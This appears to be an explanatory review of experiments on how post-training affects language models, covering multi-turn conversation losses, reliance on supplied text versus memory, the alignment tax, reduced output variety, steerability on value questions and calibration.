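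Next they selected 237 conversations in which splitting the task had lowered the score, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure may overstate the benefit of replacing replies, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and had chosen conversations that went badly, some of which would probably have improved on a second run without any edit. More than half of the replacements made no difference. A bad early guess can spoil a conversation, but the small average gain suggests that such guesses explain only part of the loss. Some earlier replies also contain useful work, which the replacement deletes.

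### Mismatched intent, or a habit that training can change

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are able to do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. They split the probability of a reply R, given the conversation C, into two parts:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

Here I is a possible intent, or one reading of what the user wants. The first factor describes how well the model carries out a task once it is clear, and the second how well it infers the task from the conversation. If a model identifies the right task 70% of the time, and then carries it out correctly 90% of the time, it will succeed in about 63% of cases, ignoring those where it misreads the task but still gives the right answer.

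Liu and colleagues argue that a model fills in missing details with what a typical user would want. It may then treat the user's next fragment as approval of its guess, when the user meant to correct it. To address this, they add a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction and passes it to the assistant. This second model uses written rules derived from earlier failures, such as the rule that a user who has not approved a solution is not satisfied with it. They report substantial recoveries with models including GPT-5.2.

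They also claim that neither larger models nor better training can close the gap, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. Information is missing in the early turns, but by the last turn of Laban and colleagues' conversations, the user has normally supplied all of it, and the same information is enough when given all at once as a list. The remaining gap is therefore a failure to use information in the prompt.

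Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, showed that training can correct much of this failure. They trained five chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and OLMo families, in two stages. The first stage was SFT on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail until it has everything it needs. This made the models wait too often. In the second stage, one copy of each model received all the pieces in a single message and another received them over several turns. Training moved the second copy's token probabilities for the final answer towards those of the first.

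On school mathematics problems that arrived in pieces, the trained models reached 92 to 100% of their original single-turn performance. By another measure in the paper, training recovered 75 to 100% of the performance lost when problems were split. The two measures can differ considerably. If a model scores 80% on complete problems and 50% on split ones, and training raises the second score to 76%, it has reached 95% of single-turn performance and recovered 87% of the loss.

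The 92 to 100% figure applies only to mathematics, the subject of the training. With a little additional training, the models also recovered most of the loss on database queries and calls to software tools. Training and testing used the same kind of simulated user, and real users are less orderly. Even so, the result contradicts the claim that training cannot help and supports the view that these models already had the ability to solve the problems.

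### The user's words against the model's own

In a long conversation, the user's earlier turns may contradict the model's. A model that always sides with itself cannot be corrected, but always siding with the user makes it too easily swayed. The 2025 paper *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* measures which side a model favors by showing it conversations in which the two speakers gave conflicting information, then asking a question about that information.

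Open-weight chat models with ordinary instruction tuning clearly favoured the user's turns, while reasoning models favoured them only weakly. The researchers then varied the training to find the cause. Training on human preferences strengthened this tendency, and training on written-out chains of reasoning weakened it. DPO could shift it in either direction, given suitable pairs. Because the researchers changed the training itself, these results are more direct evidence of an effect of post-training than a comparison of finished models.

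The result also complicates the explanation for the losses in split conversations. Those models seemed to rely too much on their own earlier answers, although chat models generally lean towards the user. Both findings can hold if the fragments that users add do not openly contradict the earlier answer. For example, "Two melt every 15 minutes" adds new information, and the model has to work out that "three hours" is no longer right.

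### What base models would add

Sharma, Koneru, Shapira, Laban, Li, Liu, Chen and their colleagues tested only post-trained models. Several of them nevertheless suggest that post-training causes the problems they report. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe early guessing as a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasion. This explanation fits the preference data in which rejected replies contained questions more often than preferred ones, but it is a conjecture without a base model for comparison.

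Pretraining could produce similar behaviour. In written dialogues, people often back down when told "I don't think that's right", and a model that predicts such dialogues well would do the same. Text also tends to stay consistent with what came before it, so a base model that has just written "three hours" may well continue on that assumption. Post-training can also reduce the influence of an unsupported claim. It did so in the tests of three small models with a single false sentence, although nothing marked that sentence as the user's.

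A fair comparison is harder to set up here than for a question about capitals, because the example conversations that make a base model act as an assistant also affect how it responds to a challenge. The base model will probably copy the assistant in the examples, whether that assistant stands firm or apologises when challenged. Researchers would have to try both kinds of example at each stage of training to see at which stage the deference begins.

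## Training experiments on the use of context

To find out which part of post-training changes a model's use of context, researchers can train copies of one model on datasets that differ in only one way. Such experiments show that fine-tuning can make a model rely more on its prompt or more on its memory, depending on which of the two helps it predict the training replies.

### A rise and then a fall

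Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned three base models with about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Pythia) on three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 training steps, they used three knowledge-conflict tests to measure how much the models relied on context.

One test has 400 questions about invented world events. In one passage, an earthquake destroys Kabul in 2030 and the government moves to Herat. The model must then name the capital of Afghanistan. Another test uses biographies of 500 real people with names and achievements swapped. In the last test, the model must give a famous quotation an unusual ending. The user supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow" and wants a phrase that ends in "heavy", so the model has to avoid writing "fonder".

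Context reliance first rose and then fell in all three model families and with all three datasets. When Llama 2 was trained on TULU, its overall reliance rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. Its reliance rose from 40% to almost 90% on the invented world events before declining, and from 40% to 70% on the quotations, where it peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data. Scores on standard benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and reading kept improving long after context reliance had begun to fall.

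The early rise is hard to interpret because some of it may come from the models learning to answer questions at all. A decline in that ability doesn't explain the later fall, since the models were still getting better at answering other questions.

Some of the fall may be the healthy scepticism that Pandere and colleagues saw in finished chat models, as when a model answers "Homer" after a passage that credits the astronomer Johannes Kepler with the *Iliad*. But scepticism does not explain the result of the quotation test, where the user makes no false claim and only asks for a particular word. The fall also persisted when the prompt told Llama 2 to answer only from the supplied text. At least part of the fall is therefore a failure to follow instructions.

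### Examples that the model can answer from memory

Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the training data, mostly with Llama 2 and Alpaca. They first checked whether fine-tuning had taught the model facts that contradict the tests. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention a country or its capital. When they removed these examples, the model's reliance on context in a test about capitals still rose and then fell.

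Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include a supplied text, but this shortage did not explain the pattern either. Training on those examples alone produced the same pattern, and so did training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

The explanation that survived is that many examples include a text the model does not need. The paper distinguishes three kinds of training example.

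| Kind of example | Illustration | Where the model can find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The text is essential | Emmy loved playing the violin. What instrument did Emmy play? | Only in the text |
| The text repeats known facts | Einstein loved playing the violin. What instrument did Einstein play? | In the text or in memory |
| There is no text | What is the capital of Thailand? | Only in memory |

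A text can also become unnecessary partway through a reply. If a user names a country and asks for its top five goalscorers, the model needs the country's name to produce the first player, but it can infer the other four from the players already listed.

To find the examples that require the text, the researchers hid the text and measured how well the model still predicted each reply. They then removed the 25% of examples whose replies were most predictable without it. Afterwards, context reliance barely fell with Alpaca and did not fall with SQuAD. The smaller dataset cannot explain the improvement, because keeping only the 30% of Alpaca examples that include a text had not prevented the fall.

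### Why the model returns to memory

Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a model that has one layer and one attention head. Its input is three tokens, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital", which stand for the context, the subject and the relation that the question asks about. The score of a possible answer a is

$$z(a) = w_c\, v_c(a) + w_s\, v_s(a) + w_r\, v_r(a)$$

The weights w are the last token's attention weights on the context (c), the subject (s) and itself (r). Each v(a) measures how strongly a token supports answer a. Parametric memory is in $v_s$, which is high for "Bangkok" if pretraining has linked "Bangkok" to "Thailand". The model reads the context by giving it a large weight $w_c$.

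The violin examples show how training first raises this weight and then lowers it. The following probabilities are invented.

| | Probability of "violin" before tuning | Loss | Probability after the model learns to read | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmy | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Einstein | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

At first, nearly all the loss comes from the Emmy example, about whom the model has no stored information. Training reduces this loss by moving attention to the context. Once the model uses the context well, most of the remaining loss comes from the Einstein example. Einstein's name supports "violin" more strongly than the context does, so training can reduce the loss further by moving attention back to the name.

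This second shift does no harm on either training example, but it does when context and memory disagree. If the input is "Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital", the context supports Chiang Mai and the subject, Thailand, supports Bangkok. A model that has moved its attention back to the subject is more likely to answer "Bangkok".

Examples with no text add to the shift because they always push attention towards the subject. Training also adds to it by changing the support values themselves. After one pass, the model may have linked Emmy to the violin, which makes the text less useful on the next pass.

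The proof covers two training steps with a suitably chosen step size, so it shows only that the reversal can happen. In Llama 2, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. This fits the theory, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that attention caused the change in the full-sized model.

### Remedies with limited gains

Removing examples with redundant texts lowered scores on standard benchmarks. It is also impractical for the many datasets that do not store the text separately from the question.

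Goyal and colleagues therefore tried adding examples in which the passage and the correct reply both contradict known facts. Adding examples equal to 10% of Alpaca clearly raised reliance on context for the altered biographies, which resemble those examples, but did not help with the quotations. It also lowered accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%, probably because SQuAD's passages agree with the facts. Adding examples equal to 1% of TULU had little effect on either.

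They also tried training only the parameters that produce the queries and keys of attention. This lets the model change which parts of the text it attends to while limiting how many new facts it stores. Context reliance improved on the invented world events but not on the biographies or quotations, and benchmark scores could fall. The marker that Wang and colleagues added to context-dependent examples had similarly uneven results.

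### Training with and without supporting text

Lee and colleagues directly compared the effects of the two kinds of data. They trained two copies each of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the same 29,000 instructions and replies. For one copy of each model, the training data also included passages that supported the replies. For both copies, they computed the loss only on the replies.

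They then tested both copies on eleven sets of questions with supporting text. The table gives the average scores and the scores on one set whose text contradicts well-known facts.

| Base model | All eleven tests: trained without text | Trained with text | Conflict test: trained without text | Trained with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
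| Qwen2.5 | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Training with text raised the overall average by 5.5 points and the conflict score by about 15, but the copy trained with text did worse in 5 of the 33 comparisons. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, because the test passages were presented in the same form as the training data.

When the researchers removed the text at test time, the result reversed, and the copies trained without text answered better from memory. On seven tests of general language understanding, the two Llama 3.1 copies scored 68.4 and 68.2. Training with text therefore seems to have changed where the model gets its facts more than it changed the model's general ability.

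Attention changed in the same direction. For each token of a reply, Lee and colleagues recorded which part of the input received the most attention. The supplied text received the most for 60.6% of tokens in the copy trained with text and 23.6% in the other copy, which attended more to the reply it had already written.

A further experiment replaced the facts in the training data with false ones. Copies trained without passages memorised the false facts more strongly and lost more of their earlier knowledge than copies trained with passages, which presumably had less need to store the false answers because they could get them from the text.

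*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), an earlier version of the study, shows that the loss mask also matters. When the loss included the passage's tokens as well as the reply's, the models used supplied text less well and recalled more from memory. Storing a passage's content helps a model predict the passage, but if it only has to predict the reply, it can get that content from the context.

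These results are compatible with the fall in context reliance that Goyal and colleagues found even when every training example had a text. Goyal and colleagues compared a model with its own earlier peak, while Lee and colleagues compared two models after training. A model's reliance on context can fall from its peak and still end up higher than that of a model trained on examples without texts.

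### More relevant documents, weaker memory

Adding documents to a prompt makes it longer as well as more informative. To separate these effects, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (*Information Abundance Paradox*, 2026) gave every training question exactly eight documents. Zero, four or all eight came from the question's subject area, and the rest from unrelated areas. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on difficult multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology.

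Training with more relevant documents improved accuracy when the test supplied documents that supported the right answer. It generally lowered accuracy when the test supplied no documents, and it made the models easier to mislead with documents that supported a wrong answer. The paper calls this pattern "context addiction". The number of documents was fixed, so it cannot explain the pattern.

To reach a given accuracy, a model with a long context does not need to store more information than a model with a short one, because it can ignore the extra text and do the same thing. If the extra text contains the answer, it may need to store less. This argument does not show that training will find the solution that stores less.

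Very small models trained from scratch were given worked examples of a rule before each question. For simple operations on bits and strings, more examples made the models more dependent on them, to the point that consistently wrong examples misled them. For arithmetic with remainders, extra examples made no difference. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models become dependent on examples when copying the pattern from them is easier than learning the rule.

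The researchers also changed which parts of the network could learn. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and which earlier research has linked to stored facts. When only the feed-forward networks could change, the Qwen3 models did better without documents and were less easily misled by misleading ones. When only attention could change, they did better with supporting documents but were easier to mislead. This is causal evidence that the two parts contribute differently, although the experiment used only three of the smaller models.

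The same principle can explain why supplied text strengthens memory in some experiments and weakens it in others. Training favours the easier way to predict the reply. Using memory is easier when the model already knows the answer, as it might with a question about Einstein's violin, while reading is easier when the model doesn't know the answer to a legal question and the documents contain it. The number of examples that include a document is therefore a poor guide to what a dataset will teach, because the effect also depends on what the model knew beforehand.

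### Faithful answers against helpful ones

Training a model to stick to a text can weaken its other skills as an assistant. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, to answer questions from passages and summarise news articles. Its score for following open-ended instructions, as rated by GPT-4, fell by 37.9%.

Shorter replies account for some of the drop in score. The answers in one of the training sets averaged 6 tokens, compared with 305 in typical instruction data, and raters tend to prefer fuller replies. On prompts where the reply stayed about as long as before, the score still fell by 22.0%, compared with 36.8% on a random sample of prompts from the same collection.

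They also ran the two stages in the opposite order, starting from a base model of the same size. They trained the model first on passages and articles, then on open-ended instructions without any supplied text. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Its faithfulness score, which measures whether the source supports what the model wrote, fell from 0.82 to 0.55 for summaries and full-sentence answers. The drop was small when the answer was a phrase copied from the passage.

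Length again mattered. Long replies lost more faithfulness than short ones, but short replies also lost a good deal. In both training orders, the second stage weakened the skill taught in the first. This result does not show that the two skills are incompatible, because the model practised only one in each stage.

### What rewards can teach

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already does at least occasionally. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games so that they would know exactly what the models had learned to expect.

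In one game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time if the lock is normal. If the lock has changed, the key never works and a hammer does. Let ν be the share of locks that have changed. After k failures with the key, the probability that this lock is one of them is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\, 0.2^k}$$

If ν is 5%, one failure raises the probability to 21% and a second raises it to 57%. Because moves are limited, switching to the hammer becomes the better choice at about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice.

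Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, close to the probabilities in the formula. Afterwards, the figures were 10% and 77%. Training had made the models rely more on either their prior expectation or the new evidence, depending on which earned more reward, so reinforcement learning does not inherently favor one over the other.

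However, when the original games showed the switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned it, and training reduced the small remaining probability of the hammer by a quarter to a half. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, and it learns nothing about the hammer from a group in which no attempt uses it and wins. According to Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a run needed about 35 groups containing a win with the hammer to have an even chance of learning the switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it.

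The models had at most 85 million parameters and knew only a small artificial language, so the threshold of 35 may not hold for chat models. But the underlying limit comes from how the algorithm works. If earlier post-training has made a model almost never question a document or correct a remembered fact, rewarding it for doing so may have little effect without much more training.

### Losing the other side of a question

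Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model towards one side of a value question makes it less able to answer from the other side's point of view when a user asks it to.

The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which reflects different attitudes towards uncertainty. The questions cover six such contrasts, including individual choice against obligations to the group, and deference to authority against equal voice. For each contrast, the researchers trained one copy of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side, which gave twelve copies per model. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training.

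They tested each copy in three ways. First, they recorded which answer it chose when given no instruction. Second, to measure steerability, they told it to answer according to one side and then, separately, the other. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. Third, to measure recognition, they described a side and asked which answer expressed it, again requiring correct choices for both sides. The averages for Llama 3.1 on questions it had not trained on were as follows.

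| | Before training | After three passes of SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side without instructions | balanced by design | 100% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% |
| Recognises the answer for either side | 76% | 11% |

Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The loss was equally severe on questions about work and family, so the models had learned a general preference, not just the answers to particular questions.

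### Failing to recognise or refusing to answer

Steering can fail in two ways, which Dierking and colleagues call "can't" and "won't". Suppose the user asks for a travel plan that leaves room for uncertainty, and the model chooses the detailed itinerary. If it also picks the detailed itinerary when asked which answer tolerates uncertainty, it has failed to recognise the requested view ("can't"). If it identifies the flexible plan but does not choose it when told to, it has recognised the view but has not adopted it ("won't").

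Most steering failures occurred on questions where recognition failed too, and refusals accounted for a smaller share. This overlap suggests that the training damaged the models' understanding of the other side, but it could also reflect a habit of choosing the trained answer whatever the question. Random guessing would pass the multiple-choice recognition test on 25% of questions, since the model has to be right about both sides. The trained model scored 11%, and a score below chance suggests such a habit rather than a loss of knowledge about what the other answer means.

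The models' free-text replies support this second reading. Another language model rated Llama's replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully takes the requested side. When the instruction went against the training, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Llama still argued for the requested side on average, though less strongly, even though it almost never chose that side's answer in the multiple-choice test.

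Dierking and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by giving the trained Llama models further SFT only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. After a few updates, recognition and steerability rose to over 90% on new questions. The models largely kept their preference for the trained side when they had no instructions.

The repair shows that a strong default and good steerability can coexist, and that the one-sided training had not erased what the models needed to take the other side. It does not prove that lost recognition caused the loss of steerability. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the extra training may only have taught the models to use the description in the prompt again. Before any training, Llama was steerable on more questions than it recognised, so it could follow the instruction without passing the recognition test.

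### Preference training and disagreement

DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama also reduced steerability in the multiple-choice test. For a given amount of training, a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability more, as one would expect if the cause is how strongly training changes the model.

The free-text results after RLHF did not fit this pattern. Steerability fell during training, but the models with the weakest penalty were still more steerable at the end than some with stronger penalties. The score was 5.38 with a penalty strength (β) of 0.001 and 4.31 with 0.1. These models are also harder to measure, because many of them put most of their probability on something other than the two answer letters, and at some settings about a third of the free-text replies were malformed. There is fairly good evidence that one-sided RLHF reduces steerability, but the evidence on the role of the penalty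 is mixed.

The researchers also trained reward models on data in which some judgements favoured the other side. With a 75 to 25 split and the weakest penalty, Llama chose the majority's side on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous judgements (92%). With a 55 to 45 split, it chose that side on 70%.

### Mixed training data

Dierking and colleagues note that their setup is not meant to describe deployed models, whose post-training combines many goals and values. Several of the other experiments also used only one kind of data at a time, so they show what a skewed dataset can do but don't measure how far released chat models have shifted.

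Training on a mix of examples with and without supporting text limits the losses but does not remove them. Lee and colleagues varied the share of examples with supporting text and found that about half gave the best balance. Two separate models, one for prompts with a text and one for prompts without, still did better than any single model trained on a mixture.

Wu and colleagues improved on simple mixing by taking a model trained on both kinds of data and training it further on its own best replies. The model wrote several replies to each prompt, and the researchers scored them for faithfulness, instruction following and accuracy. Training on 8,000 of the best examples raised faithfulness by up to 18.8% compared with mixing alone, without lowering the instruction-following score. The researchers used the same scoring methods to choose the training replies and to test the result, so part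 of the gain may be specific to those methods.

In these experiments, the training mix determined which source a model used by default and how easily an instruction could change that default. Much of the lost behaviour could be recovered, sometimes with little extra training. A developer who wants a model to read carefully, recall facts and adopt unfamiliar views on request therefore needs training examples that require each skill and a separate test for each, because benchmark scores can keep rising while one skill declines.

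## Training experiments on variety and skills

Post-training can unintentionally weaken a model's abilities. OpenAI measured such losses when it built InstructGPT and found a partial remedy. Researchers later tested models at each stage of training to see how much variety their replies lost, whether their confidence still matched their accuracy, and what the models gained.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

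Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers which replies they preferred and also ran their models on standard language tests. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts lowered several test scores, a loss they call an alignment tax. They wanted to keep this loss small because a large one would give people a reason to use models without such training. The table shows the largest models' scores when the prompt contained worked examples.

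| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and adding up facts in a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

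The last column shows the remedy. The researchers added the pretraining task to the RLHF objective J:

$$J_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = J(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}} \big[ \log p_\theta(x) \big]$$

Each update then raised the reward of the model's replies and improved its prediction of ordinary text. Training used a γ of 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every reply, which doubled the training time. Labellers liked the resulting replies about as much as before.

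Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as well as mixing in pretraining text. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on replies to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts seldom require. Pretraining text exercises many of those abilities.

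With worked examples in the prompt, the mixture removed the loss on SQuADv2 and left losses of two to three points on DROP and translation. Without examples, larger losses remained. InstructGPT scored 59.9 on SQuADv2 against GPT-3's 64.3, and 15.2 on DROP against 27.5. The model trained with SFT alone scored similarly low on DROP without examples (15.8) but matched GPT-3 with them. Part of the loss may therefore come from how the models phrase their answers, because the score measures word overlap with a short expected answer and a full sentence scores badly.

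The training that weakened some skills also made the models more truthful. On customers' tasks that should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of replies, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, the largest GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 75%, and adding pretraining text to restore the weakened skills lowered it to 69%.

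OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. Developers have since begun to move assistant-like data into pretraining, as the Olmo 3 team did, which leaves post-training less to change. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model whose pretraining included instructions in its second stage and records of agents at work in its third. During the third stage, before any post-training, the share of software faults the model could repair rose from 10.2% to 27.3%. That stage also trained the model on longer texts, which may explain part of the rise.

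### Variety after SFT and after RLHF

Standard tests usually score one answer to each question, so they can't detect when a model starts giving everyone the same answer. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports an early controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, once with each method. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the RLHF summaries higher on both Reddit posts and news articles, which the model had not been trained to summarise. In a second experiment with general instructions, RLHF had the clearest advantage on multi-step instructions that differed most from the training data.

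But when each model wrote 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning. The general-instruction models did not differ meaningfully in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts, so the evidence that RLHF reduces variety covers only summaries. Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should preserve variety according to the formula for the ideal model, but in their runs it lowered both quality and variety.

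Another early study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that SFT and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether variety is measured in the next token or in whole replies.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues give the most detailed account of where variety disappears. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, the three stages of the Think line, the three stages of the Instruct line, and six RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO. Each model wrote 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and disputed questions. For the Think models, the researchers compared only the final answers, not the written reasoning.

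Their main measure concerns meaning. A separate language model turns each reply into a vector e, and replies with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. With K replies, the score is the average distance over all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big)$$

Suppose a model writes three stories, two about a lighthouse keeper and one about a robot. If the lighthouse stories are 0.1 apart and the robot story is 0.7 from each of them, the score is the average distance between pairs, (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3, or 0.5. If all three stories were about lighthouse keepers and each pair was 0.1 apart, the score would be 0.1. The 16 replies in the experiment make 120 pairs.

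The base model averaged 0.32, the finished Think model 0.12 and the finished Instruct model 0.11. The next table shows each stage's contribution as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The loss shown for the Instruct line after SFT came from the Think checkpoint it started from, which had already lost 62% of its variety. The Instruct line's own round of SFT restored 24 of those 62 points, and DPO then removed almost as much as SFT had restored. In the Think line, DPO had little variety left to remove.

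Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training replies. Two reasoning models wrote the replies used to train Think, while the Instruct data came from more sources. The researchers advise developers to use several models to write example replies. This advice is plausible, but the two datasets also differed in the kinds of replies, and no one trained the base model directly on the Instruct data. A direct test would vary only the number of models that wrote the replies.

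The RL-Zero models may have kept so much of their variety partly because training had changed them so little. On school mathematics, they were right in 50 to 61% of single attempts, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Variety also depended on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

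The researchers also checked whether the Think models' replies were alike because the models reason in writing before they answer. When the researchers made the models skip this step, accuracy fell by as much as 32 points on the hardest tasks, but variety did not return, except slightly in stories. The loss of variety must therefore come from how training changed the parameters.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

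A model that stops making mistakes also loses variety, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. This loss doesn't hurt users. To separate it from other losses of variety, Karouzos and colleagues computed the variety score twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 replies and once for only the correct ones.

Suppose training lowers the variety score from 0.30 to 0.10 for all replies, and from 0.20 to 0.10 for correct ones (these numbers are invented). The drop for correct replies is half the total drop, so half of the lost variety is a narrowing of the right answers. In the experiment, this share was 83% for instructions with checkable constraints and 57 to 64% for mathematics. It was 38% and less than 10% on two coding tests, although a measure made for prose may miss differences between programs.

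Variety among correct answers is useful when a model is asked the same question many times and its most frequent answer is taken, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 attempts at each school mathematics problem, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4, but the Think model was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that each solved about 49% of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics gained 15 points, and its correct answers were twice as varied as those of the Think model without its written reasoning, which gained 7.

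Voting lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception that the question was designed to test.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Quality and variety conflict most sharply in story writing. The researchers gave the models short story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini compare each story with one by the base model. The finished Think and Instruct models won more than 97% of the comparisons. But the average distance between a model's 16 stories for the same prompt fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. Another measure estimates how many clearly different stories the 16 amount to, and it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

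The Think model's stories scored 0.80 on a measure of distinct words and phrases, up from 0.23. The models used varied words to tell similar stories, so a measure of vocabulary alone would have shown an improvement.

A judge who compares two stories can't tell whether the model's next fifteen would be much the same, and the preference data for DPO don't show this either. Someone who wants a single bedtime story gets a better one from the chat model, but a teacher whose whole class uses the same prompt, or a writer looking for an unusual idea, may be worse off. The RL-Zero models did not solve this problem, because they kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons with it.

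On questions about contested values, the Think model's replies had 78% less variety than the base model's. The measure does not show which views, if any, disappeared. The comparison of Llama 2 models showed that a chat model may put several views into one reply, and such replies would resemble one another even if no view had been lost.

### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers can take a model's confidence from the probability it gives an answer, from a number it states when asked, or from how often it repeats the answer over many attempts. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups b by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

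$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have 90% confidence, and 75% of those 60 are right. The other 40 have 60% confidence, and 60% of those are right. The error is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The best-known result comes from the 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which found that the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made the match much worse. The two versions did about equally well on exams, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

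The formula for the ideal model suggests how this could happen. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to one answer and 30% to the only alternative, and its more likely answer is right 70% of the time. If that answer earns 0.2 more reward and β is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and its probability becomes 95%. The model's more likely answer is the same as before, so it is still right 70% of the time.

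*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) confirms the effect in more recent, open-weight models. It reports that instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than their base models, with or without the chat template. The paper also placed a possible answer to a question in either the assistant's or the user's turn and asked models how likely the answer was to be correct. According to the summary in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own. Role markers can therefore change a model's confidence in the same answer.

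Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on sorting users' messages by purpose. The tuned model was worse calibrated in five pairs and better calibrated in three. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, calibration error fell from 0.173 in the base model to 0.066 in the tuned one. These results are weaker evidence than tests that read the models' probabilities directly, because the study could only approximate confidence from the models' free text. The prompts also contained no worked examples, which puts base models at a disadvantage.

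*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measures a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly, grouping answers that mean the same, and taking the largest group's share of the answers. Base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly, but post-training could break this. When the models reasoned through mathematics problems in writing, base models were also poorly calibrated, but they were underconfident. A model that gives the same answer every time counts as fully confident, so training that makes answers more alike also raises confidence, whether or not the answers are right.

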